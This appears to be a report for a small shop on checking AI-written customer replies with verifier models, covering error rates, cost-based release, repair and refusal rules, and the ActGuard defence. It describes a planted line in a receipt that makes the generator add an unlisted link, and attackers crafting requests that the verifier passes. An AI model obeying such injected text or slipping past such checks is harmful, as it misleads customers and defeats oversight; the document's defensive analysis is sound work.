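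Song calls the Claude records unverified because there is no raw model output to support them. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but he can't rule out that it had access to them.

Song also repeated the comparison on existing data on 900 model responses from early 2024. A mixed pair of reviews found 0.5 points more of the faulty responses than two same-model reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. He concludes that this neither confirms nor contradicts his main result. Together, these results give the shop a reason to test an outside model, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much the shop will gain.

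### When a stronger verifier helps

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on maths, knowledge and reasoning problems, without showing the verifier the correct answer. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, although a stronger verifier made little difference on easy problems. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's ability, and on hard ones it improved only once that ability passed a certain level. In some cases, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

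The generator's ability also had a large effect, since stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite this study as reporting that one verifier rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's.

The earlier example of a better generator is therefore too optimistic, because it kept the miss rate at 20%. If the remaining errors were subtler and the miss rate rose to 50%, the verifier would catch 5 of the 10 bad drafts instead of 8 and raise just as many false alarms. The better generator would still be an improvement, since 5 bad drafts would get through instead of 20 with the weaker one, but the verifier would contribute much less.

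A verifier's type doesn't reliably predict whether it will accept too many answers or reject too many. Gupta and Joshi report that model verifiers tend to accept too many. The verifier that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on maths problems rejected only 16.2% of right ones. But another model, trained to score answers, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Superficial features of the text can also sway some model judges.

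Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the pattern of a verifier's errors during training matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of bad answer, the model being trained can learn to produce it. In one experiment, such a flaw reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. The shop doesn't train its generator, but it would face a milder version of this risk if staff kept rewriting the generator's prompt until more drafts passed.

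### Which models the shop should try

A strong model from another company is probably the best starting point for the four checks. It avoids the worst of self-preference, and if it is at least as capable as the generator, it has a reasonable chance of catching difficult errors. The generator in a fresh session is a useful comparison because the shop already pays for it and can set it up in an hour. If the generator does just as well on labelled drafts, the shop doesn't need to pay for another supplier.

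The shop should also test a cheap model, but Song's results with Gemini 2.5 Flash count against a cheap general one. A small model trained to check policy statements is a better candidate for that check, because the decision models came close to GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy. It could check every reply, while the stronger model judges the other three requirements.

A second model verifier is harder to justify. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote by five models reduced self-preference without removing it, and that including good judges mattered more than including models from different families. The shop should add a second verifier only if it catches enough bad drafts that the first misses to justify the extra false alarms.

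### A procedure for measuring the errors

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates for each combination of model and judge, using known correct answers. For the shop, that means labelling its own drafts:

1. Take a random sample of real drafts, including ones the verifier passed, and save everything the verifier would have seen.
2. Have two members of staff label each draft separately, requirement by requirement, without seeing any verifier's verdict. Settle their disagreements before looking at the verdicts.
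3. Add a separate set of rare, serious failures, such as refunds to the wrong person. Use past incidents where possible, and write the rest.
4. Run every candidate verifier on the same drafts, with the prompt and inputs planned for real use.
5. Calculate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each with an interval. Report "cannot tell" verdicts and failed calls separately.
6. Repeat the test after any change to either model, the prompts, the policy or the inputs.

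The test drafts should come from the generator the shop will use. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples written by other models or people can make a self-checking model look more reliable than it is. The test should also exclude drafts that staff used to improve the verifier's prompt, because the prompt has already been fitted to them.

The second model needs a separate score for serious failures. Mixing them into the random sample would make bad drafts look more common than they are, and a good score on everyday errors could hide a poor score on dangerous ones. Errors written by staff may be easier to spot than real ones, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on past incidents.

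#### Zero misses in 50 bad drafts

Suppose the verifier catches all 50 bad drafts in the test. Its observed miss rate is zero, but its real miss rate could be well above that. If the real rate is m and the drafts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n bad drafts is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 6%, this is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. So roughly one time in 22, a verifier that misses 6% of bad drafts would still get a perfect score. The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen 5% of the time:

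m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 bad drafts, that gives 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of bad drafts gives a quick approximation, here 6%. To bring the limit below 1%, the shop would need 299 bad drafts without a miss. At a base rate of 10%, it would have to label about 3,000 random drafts to find that many.

Only bad drafts help measure how often the verifier misses errors, so adding 950 good drafts to a test with 50 bad ones gives no more information about misses. Near-copies of a bad draft also add little. For example, 50 versions of the same unauthorised refund would mostly show whether the verifier can catch that particular error.

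Results with some misses are also uncertain. The shop's assumed verifier missed 20 of 100 bad drafts, which gives a 95% interval of 13% to 29% for its miss rate by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. It raised 45 false alarms in 900 good drafts, and the interval for that rate is much narrower, 3.8% to 6.6%, because there were many more good drafts than bad ones.

#### Labelling fewer drafts

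The shop can save work by sampling passed and rejected drafts separately. Suppose the verifier passes 8,750 drafts in a month and rejects 1,250. Staff label 400 of the passes and find 9 bad drafts, then label 200 of the rejections and find 128. Scaling each result up to the whole month gives:

| | Drafts in the month | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
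| Passed | 8,750 | 400 | 9 | 197 |
| Rejected | 1,250 | 200 | 128 | 800 |

The estimated miss rate is 197 out of 997, or about 20%. Simply counting the labelled drafts would give 9 out of 137, or 6.6%, and understate it by a factor of three, because the shop labelled a much larger share of the rejected drafts than of the accepted ones.

The estimated miss rate is uncertain mainly because the sample contains only 9 bad drafts among the passes. The uncertainty in that count alone allows a miss rate between about 12% and 32%. Labelling more rejections would hardly narrow this range, so any extra labelling should go to the passes. Staff can't estimate the miss rate at all if they review only drafts that the verifier has rejected.

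#### Retesting after a change

When the shop changes the verifier, it can run the old and new ones on the same labelled drafts and compare them on the drafts where their verdicts differ. Suppose the old verifier missed 20 of 100 bad drafts and the new one misses 14, because it catches 8 that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one caught. Two equally good verifiers would split 10 disagreements at least this unevenly about 11% of the time, so the shop should label more bad drafts before concluding that the new one is better.

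A new generator requires new drafts, because its errors may be different and harder to catch. Drafts also need to be relabeled when the policy changes, since a reply that promises 30 days may have been correct last month but be wrong today.

A supplier can also update a model without changing its name. Song recorded which models he requested but not which versions produced the answers, so he can't rule out such a change during his experiment. The shop should save the exact version with every verdict if the supplier provides it, and rerun a fixed set of labelled drafts every week or so. If several verdicts change when the shop has changed nothing, it should repeat the full test.

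## Deciding by expected cost what a failed check should lead to

The software should decide what to do with a rejected draft based on how likely the draft is to be bad and how serious each possible mistake would be.

### How likely a rejected draft is to be bad

With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, as before, the verifier rightly rejects a share b(1 − m) of all drafts and wrongly rejects a share (1 − b)f. The chance q that a rejected draft is bad is therefore

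q = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose the shop's base rate is still 10% and its miss rate 20%, but its list of checks rejects 10% of good drafts instead of 5%. This could easily happen, since false alarms accumulate over several checks. Of 1,000 drafts, the verifier rejects 80 bad ones and 90 good ones, so a rejected draft is bad 47% of the time, compared with 64% at the earlier false-alarm rate. It passes the other 830 drafts, of which 20 (2.4%) are bad.

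If f is zero, q is 100% whatever the base rate. A draft that fails an exact check by a tested program, such as a check of the €200 limit, is almost certainly bad, but one that fails a model's check may well be fine. The shop should therefore estimate q separately for the two kinds of check and, once it has labelled enough drafts, for each requirement.

### What each outcome costs

Suppose a released error costs the shop €10 on average and a refusal costs €4, because the customer has to get in touch again. The refusal costs the same whether the draft was good or bad, since the customer gets no answer either way. Releasing a good draft costs nothing. For a rejected draft with a 47% chance of being bad, the average costs are:

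- Release: 0.47 × €10, or about €4.70.
- Refusal: €4.
- One repair, then release: about €2.60, plus the extra call to the generator.

The repair figure assumes that repair fixes 50% of bad drafts and damages 5% of good ones. There is a 23.5% chance that the original was bad and the repair didn't fix it, and a 2.6% chance that the original was good and the repair damaged it, so the repaired draft has a 26.2% chance of being bad. Each error costs €10. Checking the repaired draft again would catch some of the remaining errors, though repeated repair has its own problems.

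Repair is the cheapest option here, but this depends on what a refusal costs. If the customer could reach staff by pressing a button, a refusal might cost only €1 and would be the best choice. Refusal would also be cheaper than a single unchecked repair if a released error cost more than about €15. The shop doesn't need exact costs, but it should check whether its choice would change within the range it considers plausible.

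The choice also changes with the base rate. This table keeps the same error rates and costs, and leaves out the price of the extra call:

| Base rate | Chance that a rejected draft is bad | Release | One repair | Refusal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | €0.75 | €0.84 | €4.00 | Release |
| 5% | 29.6% | €2.96 | €1.83 | €4.00 | Repair |
| 10% | 47.1% | €4.71 | €2.62 | €4.00 | Repair |
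| 30% | 77.4% | €7.74 | €3.98 | €4.00 | Repair, barely |
| 50% | 88.9% | €8.89 | €4.50 | €4.00 | Refusal |

At a base rate of 1%, the shop would do best to ignore the verifier, so it shouldn't be paying for one. Over 1,000 drafts, releasing everything would cost €100 (10 errors), while refusing every rejected draft would cost €448 (107 refusals and 2 missed errors). At a base rate of 10%, releasing everything costs €1,000, refusing the rejected drafts costs €880, and repairing them once costs €645, so most of the verifier's value to this shop comes from repairing drafts.

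The same arithmetic applies to drafts that pass. A passed draft has a 2.4% chance of being bad, so releasing it costs €0.24 on average, far less than a refusal. But if an error cost more than €166, refusing even the passed drafts would be cheaper. A wrongly paid refund of €240 exceeds that, although the chance of a wrong payment is lower than 2.4% because many of the missed errors would only be mistakes of wording. Still, a pass from this verifier is weak grounds for paying out large sums, which supports the shop's sign-off rule.

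### Chow's rule and confidence thresholds

If repair isn't available, the system has to choose between answering and refusing. Let P be the chance that the answer is correct, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a refusal. Answering is cheaper when (1 − P)E is less than R, or

P > 1 − R/E

This is Chow's reject rule, which C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970 for machines that recognise printed characters. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites the 1970 paper for the result that answering only above such a threshold is optimal. With the shop's costs of €10 for a wrong answer and €4 for a refusal, the threshold is 60%. A rejected draft has a 53% chance of being good, so refusing has the lower expected cost. If a refusal cost €1, the threshold would be 90%.

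OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same idea to the scoring of tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

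P − (1 − P) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when P is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The shop's threshold of 60% corresponds to a penalty of 1.5, because compared with refusing, a correct answer saves €4 and a wrong one loses €6.

The OpenAI researchers consider it impractical to base the penalties on real harm because harm depends on the application and its users. That is fair for general benchmarks, but a shop has only one application and can estimate what its own mistakes cost.

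A scoring rule gives the model a reason to be careful, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure the model knows its chance of being right. Models may also ignore the threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the OpenAI work, includes a case study of four frontier models. According to Moon, these models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

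Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Abstention evidently depended on the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all on the threshold. Larger models may do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B did use an instructed threshold, but it gave too little weight to its own confidence and so abstained somewhat too often.

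Applying the threshold in software is safer. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled answers to convert the response into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. As the threshold rose, the share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the conversion didn't always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to a less familiar set at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than never answering. The shop should therefore fit any such conversion on its own labelled drafts.

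Fewer errors don't always justify the extra refusals. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models list the information each question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 90%. On 817 multiple-choice questions, the share answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, while the models declined to answer 12.3%. At the shop's prices, the cost per 100 questions would rise from €131 to €138. An error would have to cost more than about 2.9 times as much as a refusal for this method to save money.

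### Selective Strong Verification

A doubtful draft can also go to a person. Suppose the verifier estimates the probability that each draft is good, and a staff check costs €2. For simplicity, assume that staff always judge correctly and refuse the bad drafts, and that each refusal costs another €4.

| Chance that the draft is good | Release | Staff check | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €1.00 | €2.40 | €4.00 |
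| 60% | €4.00 | €3.60 | €4.00 |
| 30% | €7.00 | €4.80 | €4.00 |

The shop should release drafts that are more than 67% likely to be correct, refuse those less than 50% likely, and send the rest to staff for checking. If the staff check cost more than €2.40, it would never be the cheapest option. In practice, staff could also correct bad drafts, which would make the check worth using more often.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, proved that two thresholds of this kind are optimal if the cheap verifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are good, and likewise for every other score. They set the cost of the strong check at 1 and assume that rejecting a bad response costs nothing. For a response with score w, the best policy picks the smallest of

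1, A(1 − w) and Bw

which are the costs of calling the strong check, accepting the response and rejecting it. A and B are the costs of accepting a bad response and rejecting a good one, relative to one strong check.

A verifier's scores need to be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that many of them lie close to 0 or 1. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a verifier that gives every draft a 0.9 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell the correct drafts from the wrong ones.

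Real verifiers are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't rely on calibration. The operator chooses a target for the share of bad responses that the system accepts without a strong check, and another for the share of good ones that it rejects without one. The algorithm then handles each response as follows:

1. The cheap verifier scores the response.
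2. The software accepts it if the score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and calls the strong check if it falls in between.
3. The software also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong check. Otherwise it would never find out about the errors among them.
4. After each strong check, the software adjusts the thresholds. If a bad response scored above the upper threshold, that threshold rises. If a bad response scored below it, the threshold falls by a smaller amount.

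With a target of 5%, each rise is 19 times as large as each fall before weighting, so the upper threshold settles where about 5% of bad responses score above it. Results from the random checks get extra weight to make up for similar cases that nobody checked. The lower threshold works the same way with good responses.

#### What the guarantee is worth

The algorithm comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of responses and any cheap verifier, however poor. With probability 1 − δ, the share of bad responses accepted without a strong check is no more than the target plus this margin:

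(1 + 2η/e) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Ne)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Ne)

N is the number of bad responses so far, η is the size of the threshold adjustments, and e is the smallest probability of a random check. The same formula applies to good responses that the system rejects, except that N is then the number of good responses so far.

The margin is very wide at first. With random checks on 10% of clear cases, an adjustment size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is over 100 percentage points after 100 bad drafts, so the guarantee rules out nothing. After 1,000 bad drafts it is about 35 points, and after 10,000 it is still about 10. At the shop's base rate, 10,000 bad drafts would take 100,000 customer requests. A small shop therefore can't rely on the guarantee and would have to measure the error rates.

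In the experiments the algorithm did much better than the guarantee requires. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the software checked one move at a time, the results were:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
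| Selective, targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, targets of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 5%, the system kept about 80% of the benefit of full checking with 39% of the strong checks. The saving was smaller on hard maths problems, where the system got 60% right with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weaker verifier's scores were less decisive there, averaging 0.64 for correct solutions, compared with 0.90 on easy problems.

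The strong verifier in the Sudoku tests was a program that had the solution, and in the maths tests it was GPT-4o with the answer key. The guarantee assumes the strong verifier's verdict is correct, so it wouldn't cover mistakes by the shop's staff, who have no answer key.

### Choosing between cheap verifiers

Selective Strong Verification uses one cheap verifier throughout, which may be a poor choice if the work changes. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, published in October, extended the method to several. For each response, their algorithm picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It measures each verifier's performance by the loss

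λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c

Here s is the verifier's score, g is 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is bad, and c is the cost of running the verifier. The operator sets λ between 0 and 1, and higher values give accuracy more weight. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, which work as before.

The paper proves a similar error guarantee, with a margin that again shrinks as responses accumulate. It also proves that the algorithm's average loss approaches that of whichever single verifier turns out to be best. This helps if the shop doesn't know which verifier to choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the best one will be any good.

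Hajihashemi and Shen tested two very small models as cheap verifiers on maths, logic puzzles, trivia and algebra, with a target of 20% for each kind of error. When each verifier was used alone with the earlier method, it accepted between 26% and 84% of bad responses. The new algorithm accepted between 14% and 20% and met both targets on all four tasks. It solved 2.8 to 10.5 percentage points more problems than the better verifier alone, and cost 2% to 10% less than the cheaper verifier alone.

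These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier guarantee, because each test had at most 3,000 responses, too few for a narrow margin. But they suggest that a weak verifier can fall far from its target before the thresholds adjust.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from choosing between verifiers. The new algorithm also used a second signal, the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that agreed with the one under review. This signal probably helped a lot, because on the maths problems the cheap verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. A fair comparison would have given the same signal to the single verifiers. To use it, the shop would also have to pay for several drafts per request, and the reported costs cover only verification. If the shop has only one or two candidate verifiers, it would do better to compare them on labelled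 drafts and pick one.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these calculations rely on averages over past drafts, but an attacker's requests won't be typical. Suppose an attacker finds a kind of request that leads to bad drafts the shop's verifier always passes, and sends 200 such requests alongside the usual 1,000. The miss rate rises from 20% to 73%, and the share of passed drafts that are bad rises from 2.4% to 21%. The average cost of an error will probably rise too, because the attacker will choose the requests that pay best.

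Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each bad draft independently has a 20% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67%. The shop should therefore limit how often the same customer can try again after a failed check, even though each retry seems to cost little.

The guarantee for Selective Strong Verification formally holds against attackers, since it makes no assumptions about which requests arrive. But Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee controls errors only on average over all responses. If the system accepts 5% of bad drafts, those could be the most harmful ones. The system also decides using only the cheap verifier's score. To block one kind of high-scoring bad draft, it has to raise the upper threshold for every draft, which makes honest customers wait longer too.

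### When a fixed rule should override the calculation

The sign-off rule should apply even if paying at once has the lower expected cost. The shop hasn't authorised the assistant to approve more than €200, and a verifier's confidence doesn't change that. Legal duties should also apply whatever the expected costs are.

A fixed rule also makes sense when the possible harm is so large that the shop can't measure the verifier's miss rate precisely enough to compare costs. Suppose an error would cost €10,000, and the verifier has caught all 50 bad drafts in a test. Its real miss rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 5.8%. Given the shop's other rates, releasing a passed draft could cost anywhere from nothing to €71 on average. A refusal costs €4, so the shop can't tell from this test whether to release even the drafts that pass.

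If an attacker can influence the inputs, the rule should depend on something the attacker can't disguise. A program should compare the limit with the amount the payment system is about to send, because the message to the customer could contain a different figure.

Each fixed rule also delays some good refunds and uses staff time, and the shop should consider both when it sets the limit. It might find that €150 or €300 works better than €200. But it should choose the limit in advance, for all refunds, and not let the software change it whenever a particular refund looks safe.

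### A decision table for the shop

The right outcome depends on what failed, whether the shop could undo the harm, and whether the missing evidence is available:

| What failed | Could the shop undo the harm? | Is the evidence available? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format, or a message that contradicts the other fields | Usually | Yes, in the draft and the order record | Repair |
| A wrong statement about the policy, such as 60 days | Partly; the customer may rely on it before a correction arrives | Yes, in the policy | Repair |
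| A promise that the policy doesn't mention, such as free return postage | Partly | No | Remove the promise; if the customer asked about it, say that the policy doesn't cover it and offer to ask staff |
| No purchase date, but the customer may have one | Not easily, once the shop has paid | Yes, if the customer supplies it | Hold the refund, say what the shop couldn't confirm and ask for proof |
| No purchase date, and nobody can supply one | Not easily, once the shop has paid | No | Refuse the refund for now and explain how to appeal, or escalate if staff may make exceptions |
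| An amount over €200 without sign-off | Not easily | Yes, staff can approve or decline | Escalate, whatever the calculation favours |
| A link that isn't on the shop's list | No, once the customer has clicked it | Yes, in the list | Block the draft, write a new one without the receipt's text, and alert staff |
| Slightly irrelevant material in an otherwise correct message | Little harm to undo | Yes | Release, or repair once if errors of this kind are common |

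Asking for proof works only if the customer notices the request and understands it.

When several checks fail, the software should make the repairs first and then apply the strictest outcome that remains, which for the coffee machine is escalation.

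## Repairing a rejected draft and when to stop

The shop's calculation favoured repair on the assumption that one attempt fixes half of the bad drafts and damages 5% of the good ones. Real repairs can do much better or much worse, partly because there are several ways to make them:

| Method | What happens | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by code | A program replaces a value with the one that the rules or records require | "approve" becomes "awaiting sign-off" | The rest of the draft may no longer match |
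| Edit the failed passage | A model rewrites one sentence or field, and the rest stays as it was | "60 days" becomes "30 days" | The new sentence may contradict the ones around it |
| Regenerate with the failure stated | The generator reads what was wrong and writes a new draft | A message with errors in several places | The new draft may lose parts that were right |
| Regenerate from cleaned inputs | The generator starts again without the suspect text | A planted link | The removed text may contain something the reply needs |

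Repairing a draft with code takes the least compute and is the most predictable method, but it works only if trusted material leaves a single right answer. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with executable rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) accept a correction without a new model call only if trusted facts entail it. By that standard, changing the answer "ja" to "yes" is a guess. The shop's sign-off rule entails that the decision can't be "approve", so a program may change that field. But the message would still describe the refund as approved, so a model has to rewrite it and the whole draft needs checking again.

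When a model makes the repair, the wording of the failure message matters. Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair faulty rules it had written in a formal language. It fixed the rule at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when given a message such as "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message named the fix. In a larger test, messages that named the fix raised the number of rules repaired within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. Syntax errors are easier to fix than a misread policy, but the shop should still write "the policy gives 30 days from purchase and the message gives 60" instead of "policy check failed".

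For small errors, editing only the failed passage risks the least damage. If the model writes just the replacement sentence and a program inserts it, the rest of the draft stays identical. This is safer than telling the model to change nothing else, because the model may not comply.

When the verdict is "cannot tell", the software should search for the missing evidence before the generator revises the draft. If the verifier couldn't find a purchase date, for example, the software should check the order record or ask the customer. Rewriting the draft won't supply the date, and may just hide the fact that it's missing.

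### After an obeyed injection

Deleting the link wouldn't properly repair the coffee machine reply. The generator followed the planted line, so the line may have influenced other parts of the draft too. Telling the generator to leave out the link wouldn't be enough either, because the line would still be in its context and the next draft might follow it in some other way. The shop has to remove the line from the context, discard the draft and start again.

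Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, automated this for agents that use tools. Their system works as follows:

1. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it might plausibly need next.
2. Before the next action runs, the software compares its tool with that prediction. If the tool is unexpected, the software looks for text in earlier tool results that may have caused the choice. It hides one passage at a time and uses a small model to measure how much the chosen tool's probability falls relative to that of an expected tool.
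3. If the tool is expected, the software searches the earlier results for the source of the action's details, such as a web address or a payee. An attacker may leave the tool alone and change only these.
4. A verifier reads the suspect passages with their neighbours, the user's request and the proposed action, and decides which passages are injections. If there are none, the action runs.
5. The software replaces each confirmed injection with a short notice. The agent then chooses a new action from the cleaned history, and the check starts again.

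The agent can still change its plan when it learns something new, because using a tool that step 1 didn't predict only triggers a closer look.

The main test was AgentDyn, a set of 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases in which the agent sometimes has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. In each cell, the first figure is without ActGuard and the second is with it:

| Agent | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
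|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 46.7% → 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 7.7% → 26.1% | 5.0% → 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.4% → 0% | 67.7% → 57.5% | 70.0% → 60.0% |

The results for GPT-4o mini are good on every measure. For Gemini, tasks without an attack improved as much as tasks under attack, so much of the gain probably came from ActGuard's detailed prompt rather than from removing injections. DeepSeek resisted most attacks by itself, and ActGuard stopped the rest but lowered the task completion rate by about ten percentage points. An operator with a resistant model might reasonably choose not to use ActGuard, unless a successful attack would be very damaging.

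False alarms are especially harmful in this kind of repair because they delete information. One in eight of the passages flagged by GPT-5 mini as the verifier was harmless, compared with about three in ten for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o mini agent then completed only 24.0% of tasks under attack, fewer than with no defence.

ActGuard's token costs were about 26% higher than an undefended agent's, and it took 106 seconds per task instead of 54. Wang and colleagues label these figures as DeepSeek's, but the success rates beside them are GPT-4o mini's, so it isn't clear which agent the costs and times describe.

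The system allows two repairs per action, and the paper doesn't specify what happens if both fail. An attacker can also exploit this limit. When the researchers planted many copies of the same injection, the attacks didn't succeed more often, but the agent completed fewer tasks because some ran out of repair attempts. If somebody sends the shop a receipt full of planted instructions, the software should stop early and pass the case to staff.

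The shop can clean its inputs more simply than ActGuard does. It needs only a date and a price, which are both in the order record, so it can leave out the receipt's text. If receipts rarely contain anything else useful, it could also leave that text out of the input for the first draft.

### When another repair is likely to help

Every repair can fix a bad draft or damage a good one, and the software doesn't know which kind it has. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derived a rule for this situation. If q is the chance that the draft is bad, one more repair changes the chance that it is good by

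q × fix rate − (1 − q) × damage rate

The first term is the expected gain from fixing a bad draft, and the second is the expected loss from damaging a good one. The result is positive when

q > damage rate / (fix rate + damage rate)

The verifier's error rates don't appear in this threshold. They matter because they determine q, which for the shop's rejected drafts was 47%. Here is what the rule gives for such a draft with three pairs of rates:

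| Fix rate | Damage rate | Threshold | Effect of one repair on the chance that the draft is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 67% | −1.2 points | Stop |
| 4.8% | 3.7% | 44% | +0.3 points | Repair |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | +20.9 points | Repair |

The first two rows describe the same experiment, on the multi-step tasks of the tool-use benchmark BFCL. Wu and colleagues give the first pair in their discussion and the second in their table of results, without explaining the difference. The threshold they list matches the second pair, so the first may be an error. The two pairs lead to opposite decisions, but the difference hardly matters in practice because this repairer changes so few drafts. At €10 per error, the shop would lose 12 cents or save 3 cents per draft, depending on the pair, before paying for the extra call. Wu and colleagues allow for that cost by letting the operator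 require a minimum gain.

The third row uses the shop's assumed rates, which give a threshold of 9%. In the earlier cost table, a rejected draft was only 7.5% likely to be bad when the base rate was 1%. This is below the threshold, so release was better than repair.

A system that stops repairing a draft shouldn't automatically release it. Wu and colleagues' system does, because its loop always ends by using some version of the answer. A draft can be 47% likely to be bad and still not be worth repairing, if the repairer is bad at fixing drafts. The shop would then refuse to answer or send the draft to staff.

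Repairing every rejected draft again and again without checking also moves the share of bad drafts towards the threshold. With a fix rate of 50% and a damage rate of 5%, the share would fall from 47% to 26%, then 17%, then 13%, but never below 9%, because at that level each round damages as many good drafts as it fixes bad ones.

#### Estimating the chance that a draft is bad

Wu and colleagues ask the verifier about each draft eight times and combine its votes with its known error rates. In one recorded case, a small model correctly calculated a charge of $75 for 15 billing intervals of 10 minutes, but the verifier accepted the answer in only four of eight votes. The researchers had deliberately given the repairer a corrupted version of the problem, with 17-minute intervals, and it changed the answer to $40. The verifier then accepted the wrong answer in six of eight votes.

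In that setting, 70% of first answers were right, and each vote accepted 36.4% of wrong answers and rejected 17.7% of right ones. At those rates, an answer with four accepting votes out of eight is about 73% likely to be bad. The repairer's threshold was 71%, so the stopping rule would have sent the correct $75 for repair too. A fifth accepting vote would have lowered the chance to 25%. One vote matters this much because the calculation treats the eight votes as independent, although they all come from one model reading the same answer. The shop's labelled drafts are a safer basis for estimating q.

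### What the repair experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested the rule with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which in most settings judged their own answers. To measure the fix and damage rates, they repaired every answer in every round, whatever the verifier's verdict. In the settings marked "corrupted", the repairer received a problem with altered numbers or conditions, while the verifier kept the original. The last four columns give the share of final answers that were right:

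| Setting | Fix rate | Damage rate | No repair | Five forced repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, school maths | 42.3% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, school maths, corrupted | 32.0% | 78.6% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 8B, school maths, corrupted | 5.1% | 93.8% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 7B, harder maths | 2.0% | 61.7% | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
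| Qwen 7B, single tool calls | 14.7% | 61.5% | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points, from the second row, compares the rule with five forced repairs from a corrupted problem, which few operators would choose. Compared with no repair, the rule gained 2.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.8). When the researchers gave the rule the true error rates instead of its own estimates, it scored 69.4%, so even this small gain may be partly luck.

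The first row, with an intact problem and a low damage rate, is the most encouraging for repair. Five repairs raised accuracy by 13.5 points, and the stopping rule lost some of that gain by stopping too soon. The fix rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the early rounds had fixed the easy errors. If the damage rate was still 2% by then, the threshold would have risen from about 5% to 38%. A fix rate measured on first repairs is therefore a poor guide to later repairs.

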